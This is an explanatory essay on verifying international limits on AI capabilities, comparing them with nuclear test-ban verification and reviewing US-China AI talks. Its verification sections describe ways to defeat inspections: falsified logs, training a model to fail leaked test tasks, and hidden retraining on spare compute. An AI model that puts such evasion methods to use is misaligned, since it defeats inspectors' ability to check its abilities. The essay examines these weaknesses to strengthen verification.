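In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other measure one of its nuclear tests on site, in Nevada in August and at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan in September. The Americans ran a cable down a hole near the bomb. The spreading shock wave crushes the cable, and how fast the cable shortens indicates the yield. Seismometers recorded the same explosions, so scientists could compare the methods. In 1990 the two governments agreed on a new protocol that allowed on-site measurements and let the host use devices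 to keep the equipment from picking up secrets about the weapon. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty finally took effect that December.

AI evaluators could copy the experiment by testing the same model with both sides' methods before either side has to submit a secret model. They could start with an open-weight model, which anyone can download. This would show whether the two sides get similar scores and, if not, why. The scores would still be less objective than a yield in kilotons, because they depend partly on how hard the tester tries, whereas an explosion has the same yield however well anyone measures it.

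START I used a different kind of cooperation, in which the parties shared telemetry from missile flight tests. Telemetry is the data a missile radios back to its builders, such as its acceleration, and a rival that can read it can estimate how much the missile can carry. The treaty banned the parties from encrypting telemetry, with limited exceptions, and required them to hand over recordings after the tests, along with the information needed to interpret them. Each side could therefore check the figures behind the treaty's rules for counting warheads.

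The AI equivalent of missile telemetry would be complete logs of each agreed test, including the model's reasoning, the tools it used and the settings of the harness. Missile builders need accurate telemetry for their own engineering, so falsifying it would hamper their work. An AI developer could more easily keep one set of logs for its staff and produce another for inspectors, so the inspectors would need to control the computer that records the logs. The other side could also learn how to carry out a cyberattack from the logs of a successful one.

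Scientists can start jointly testing ways to verify a limit before governments agree on one. In 1976, the Group of Scientific Experts, an international team of mostly seismologists, began designing a worldwide system for detecting nuclear tests. It ran large trial exchanges of data in 1984 and 1991 and began another in 1995, and negotiators of the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty built on its work. Daley considers this good evidence that joint testing can precede political agreement, but two decades is far too long for AI. He suggests short rounds of work, which could begin as parallel national exercises or unofficial ones. Participants would measure what each proposed system can detect, what information it leaks and how quickly it gives warning.

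### A check on one model

Suppose two governments have agreed that no model may complete a certain simulated cyberattack, and one of them must show that a company's new model complies. The technical studies *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describe many of the tools the governments would need. Scher also worked on MIRI's draft treaty, and Baker wrote the earlier study of nuclear inspections.

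The company first declares its models, including those it uses only internally. To check that nothing is missing, inspectors can use what both studies call compute accounting. The operator of a data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, and inspectors re-run a sample of the entries. They then check that the chip-hours left over are too few for a forbidden training run. A centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the register accounts for 97 per cent of them, the remaining 216,000 hours could still provide about 3 × 10²³ operations, for chips that perform 10¹⁵ operations a second at 40 per cent efficiency. That is less than a third of the upper threshold in MIRI's draft treaty, but more than enough for further training on an existing model, which may need only a few examples to recover a hidden skill. Compute accounting also can't cover data centres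 that inspectors don't know exist.

Next, the company commits to a particular version of the model by handing over a cryptographic fingerprint of its weights, a short string of characters computed from the whole file. Changing a single weight changes the string, but nobody can practically work backwards from the string to the weights. If the company hands over the fingerprint before it learns which tasks the testers have chosen, it can't swap in a weaker version without being caught. The testers can commit to their tasks in the same way before they see the model, so neither side can adjust its choice to get a better result.

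A fingerprint that no longer matches shows inspectors that a file has changed, but not how much the change matters. The mismatch could come from storing the weights with less precision to run the model more cheaply, which may barely affect its abilities, or from a few hours of further training, which may add a dangerous skill.

The two sides then need a computer they both trust to run the test. Scher and Thiergart suggest trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a chip. These could run only code both sides have approved, without letting either side read the other's sensitive data. Nvidia sells chips with a version of this feature. Scher and Thiergart expected basic tests of this kind to become possible soon, but warned that existing chips might not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. Baker and colleagues add that a party may not trust the chips' supplier. They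 also discuss small computing clusters that both sides could physically guard.

Even on a perfectly secure computer, the test result depends on which harness the parties use. If they run only the company's harness, it may not bring out the model's full ability. If the inspectors bring a better one, the company will want to read the code before approving it, and may learn the inspectors' best methods by doing so. Someone may also invent a stronger harness the following month, which would make the finding of compliance out of date even though the model's fingerprint had not changed.

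Test tasks can leak too, and a developer that knows them could train its model to fail them. Drawing the tasks at random from a large secret pool makes this much less useful. Suppose the pool contains 200 tasks, the developer has learned half of them, and the model is capable of solving them all. If inspectors draw 20 tasks, the chance that the developer knows all 20 is less than one in a million. The model would almost certainly face a task it had not learned to fail, and solving it would reveal the ability. This protection is weaker if training on the leaked tasks also teaches the model to fail similar ones.

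After the test, inspectors must confirm that the company is using the model they tested. They could compare fingerprints inside the data centre, or collect random answers from the running service and see whether the tested model reproduces them. If 1 per cent of answers came from a different model, and inspectors could always spot them, 300 random samples would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. But the same model can give slightly different answers to the same input because of how chips do arithmetic, so the developer would have to control that variation. Inspectors would also miss a copy running elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep the weights from leaving a data centre, then monitoring that centre closely.

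The finding would lapse whenever the developer trained the model further. Inspectors would also have to repeat the test at fixed intervals and whenever someone demonstrated a better method, because new harnesses can appear without any change to the model.

### What exists today

Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification. They believe each layer, if complete, could show compliance by itself, so using several together would make up for weaknesses in any one of them.

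| Layer | How it works | State of development in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep protected records of what they run | Some versions are common, but serious security problems remain |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Could fit existing chips, but need more design and testing |
| Physical sensors | Meters estimate how much computing took place, and trusted chips re-run samples | Technical problems unsolved; probably needs separate trusted clusters |
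| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through protected channels | Ready, but depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Precedents exist, but people may lie successfully |
| Intelligence agencies | Each state spies on the other | In use for other purposes, but hard for third parties to check |

The three layers that rely on people could start soonest, but they are probably worse at catching violations of a capability limit than at catching a giant training run. Hundreds of people may know about a secret data centre, and any of them could report it, whereas a handful of trusted engineers could give an existing model a forbidden skill. The three technical layers have a similar weakness, because Baker and colleagues designed them for projects that use thousands of chips for several months.

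Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that most of the methods they studied needed years of development. They point out that physical access can often make up for missing technology, since inspectors can already visit a data centre and count the chips. But intrusive visits are what rivals are least willing to accept, as Coe and Vaynman argue. Better devices are therefore valuable mainly because they reduce what inspectors have to see.

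Security can't make up for a poor test. Scher and Thiergart warn that the science of evaluation may be too immature to verify many important properties of AI systems. Baker and colleagues note that even if a system's score were verified to be below some limit, it would take a separate analysis to show that the limit addressed the danger.

### Cooperation on AI so far

Government AI institutes have practised joint testing, though mostly among friendly countries. In late 2024, American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot test on Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model whose weights were already public. Later exercises with more countries covered other languages and AI agents. The institutes were studying their testing methods more than the models, and they had to deal with differences in the prompts, how random the model's answers were and the number of attempts. Allies have to settle these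 details before they can compare scores, and rivals who each want a particular result will probably find it harder to agree on them.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's public models with some safeguards relaxed. Anthropic tested for behaviours such as flattery and helping with misuse. OpenAI tested whether Claude models followed instructions in the right order of priority, whether they resisted attempts to get around their safeguards, and whether they made up facts. The exercise showed that commercial rivals can test each other's models without sharing the weights. But the tests mostly covered how the models tended to behave rather than the most they could do, and neither company risked having to withdraw a model that did badly.

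The United States and China agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to hold new talks on AI safety. Former American officials quoted in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) welcomed the talks because they could give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That possibility also gives Beijing a good reason to say little.

In September the U.S. and Chinese governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the dialogue would meet by November. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred term for AI, while China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In both governments'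 versions, the two sides commit only to exchange views on risks and benefits.

On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said more specifically that he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange could start the joint technical work that Daley recommends, but it would not require either country to submit a model for testing or limit what its models can do.

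Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that both thought some minimal safeguards were a good thing. When a reporter asked what that meant, he replied that they had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. The next day Bessent announced that the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and they still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human involvement is enough, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out.

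That promise would also be harder to verify than a limit on a model's ability. A person who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds is involved in some sense. To tell how carefully the person had considered it, an outsider would probably have to examine military command systems, which neither country is likely to allow.

By early December, neither government had publicly described a formal session of the dialogue. Trump and Xi were due to meet again that month at the G20 summit in Miami. The two countries' armed forces were still negotiating a memorandum on preventing accidents, and progress had been slow, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips.

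### The case against an agreement

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, oppose any attempt to limit what AI systems can do. They argue that American courts and institutions would make the United States obey a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure China did not. They also believe China is behind in AI models and chips, so it would gain from an agreement that slowed everyone else down. They want the United States to deny its adversaries chips and know-how, and to develop AI as quickly as possible.

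They also call verification impossible in principle. Inspectors can count missiles, but the same AI model can write a legal brief, write a fraudulent email and help design a protein with "no inspectable change in inventory". According to a note in the article, Claude largely wrote the section containing this argument, based on a conversation with one of the authors, who then edited it. That doesn't make the argument wrong, and Vaynman and Volpe raise a similar concern about technologies with many uses.

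Like that concern, the argument is weaker against a limit on ability, which applies whatever people use the model for. Dodge and Hochberg don't discuss the harder problem of showing that a model lacks the forbidden ability.

Dodge and Hochberg's point about cheating is also weaker than it looks. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state's bad intentions don't prevent an agreement if the other side would detect cheating quickly enough and respond. Dodge and Hochberg cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles, but acknowledge that other governments knew about them and did nothing. Coe and Vaynman add that Britain and France thought the intrusive inspections of Germany had worked while they lasted. Versailles is therefore better evidence that governments may fail to enforce a treaty than that they can't verify one. An AI agreement could fail in the same way, particularly if responding to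 a breach would hurt the accuser's own companies.

Dodge and Hochberg's alternative needs some of the same tools. They describe smugglers who misstated where restricted chips were going and Chinese organisations that sought access to such chips through cloud services. They want controls that also cover chips already in circulation. Governments can enforce such controls only if they know where the chips are and who is using them. Baker and colleagues suggest that reliable checks on how customers use exported chips could replace some sweeping bans. Unlike inspections of Chinese laboratories, US export restrictions do not require China's consent.

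Dodge and Hochberg have a stronger case when they doubt that the two governments want the same thing. Daley accepts that verification can't create a shared interest in restraint. He expects states to agree to monitoring only if neither thinks a small temporary lead would become a lasting monopoly. If American leaders believe that the first country to build a far more capable AI system will stay ahead for good, they have little reason to sign an agreement while they are ahead, however well the inspections work. Chinese leaders would have as little reason to sign if China took the lead.
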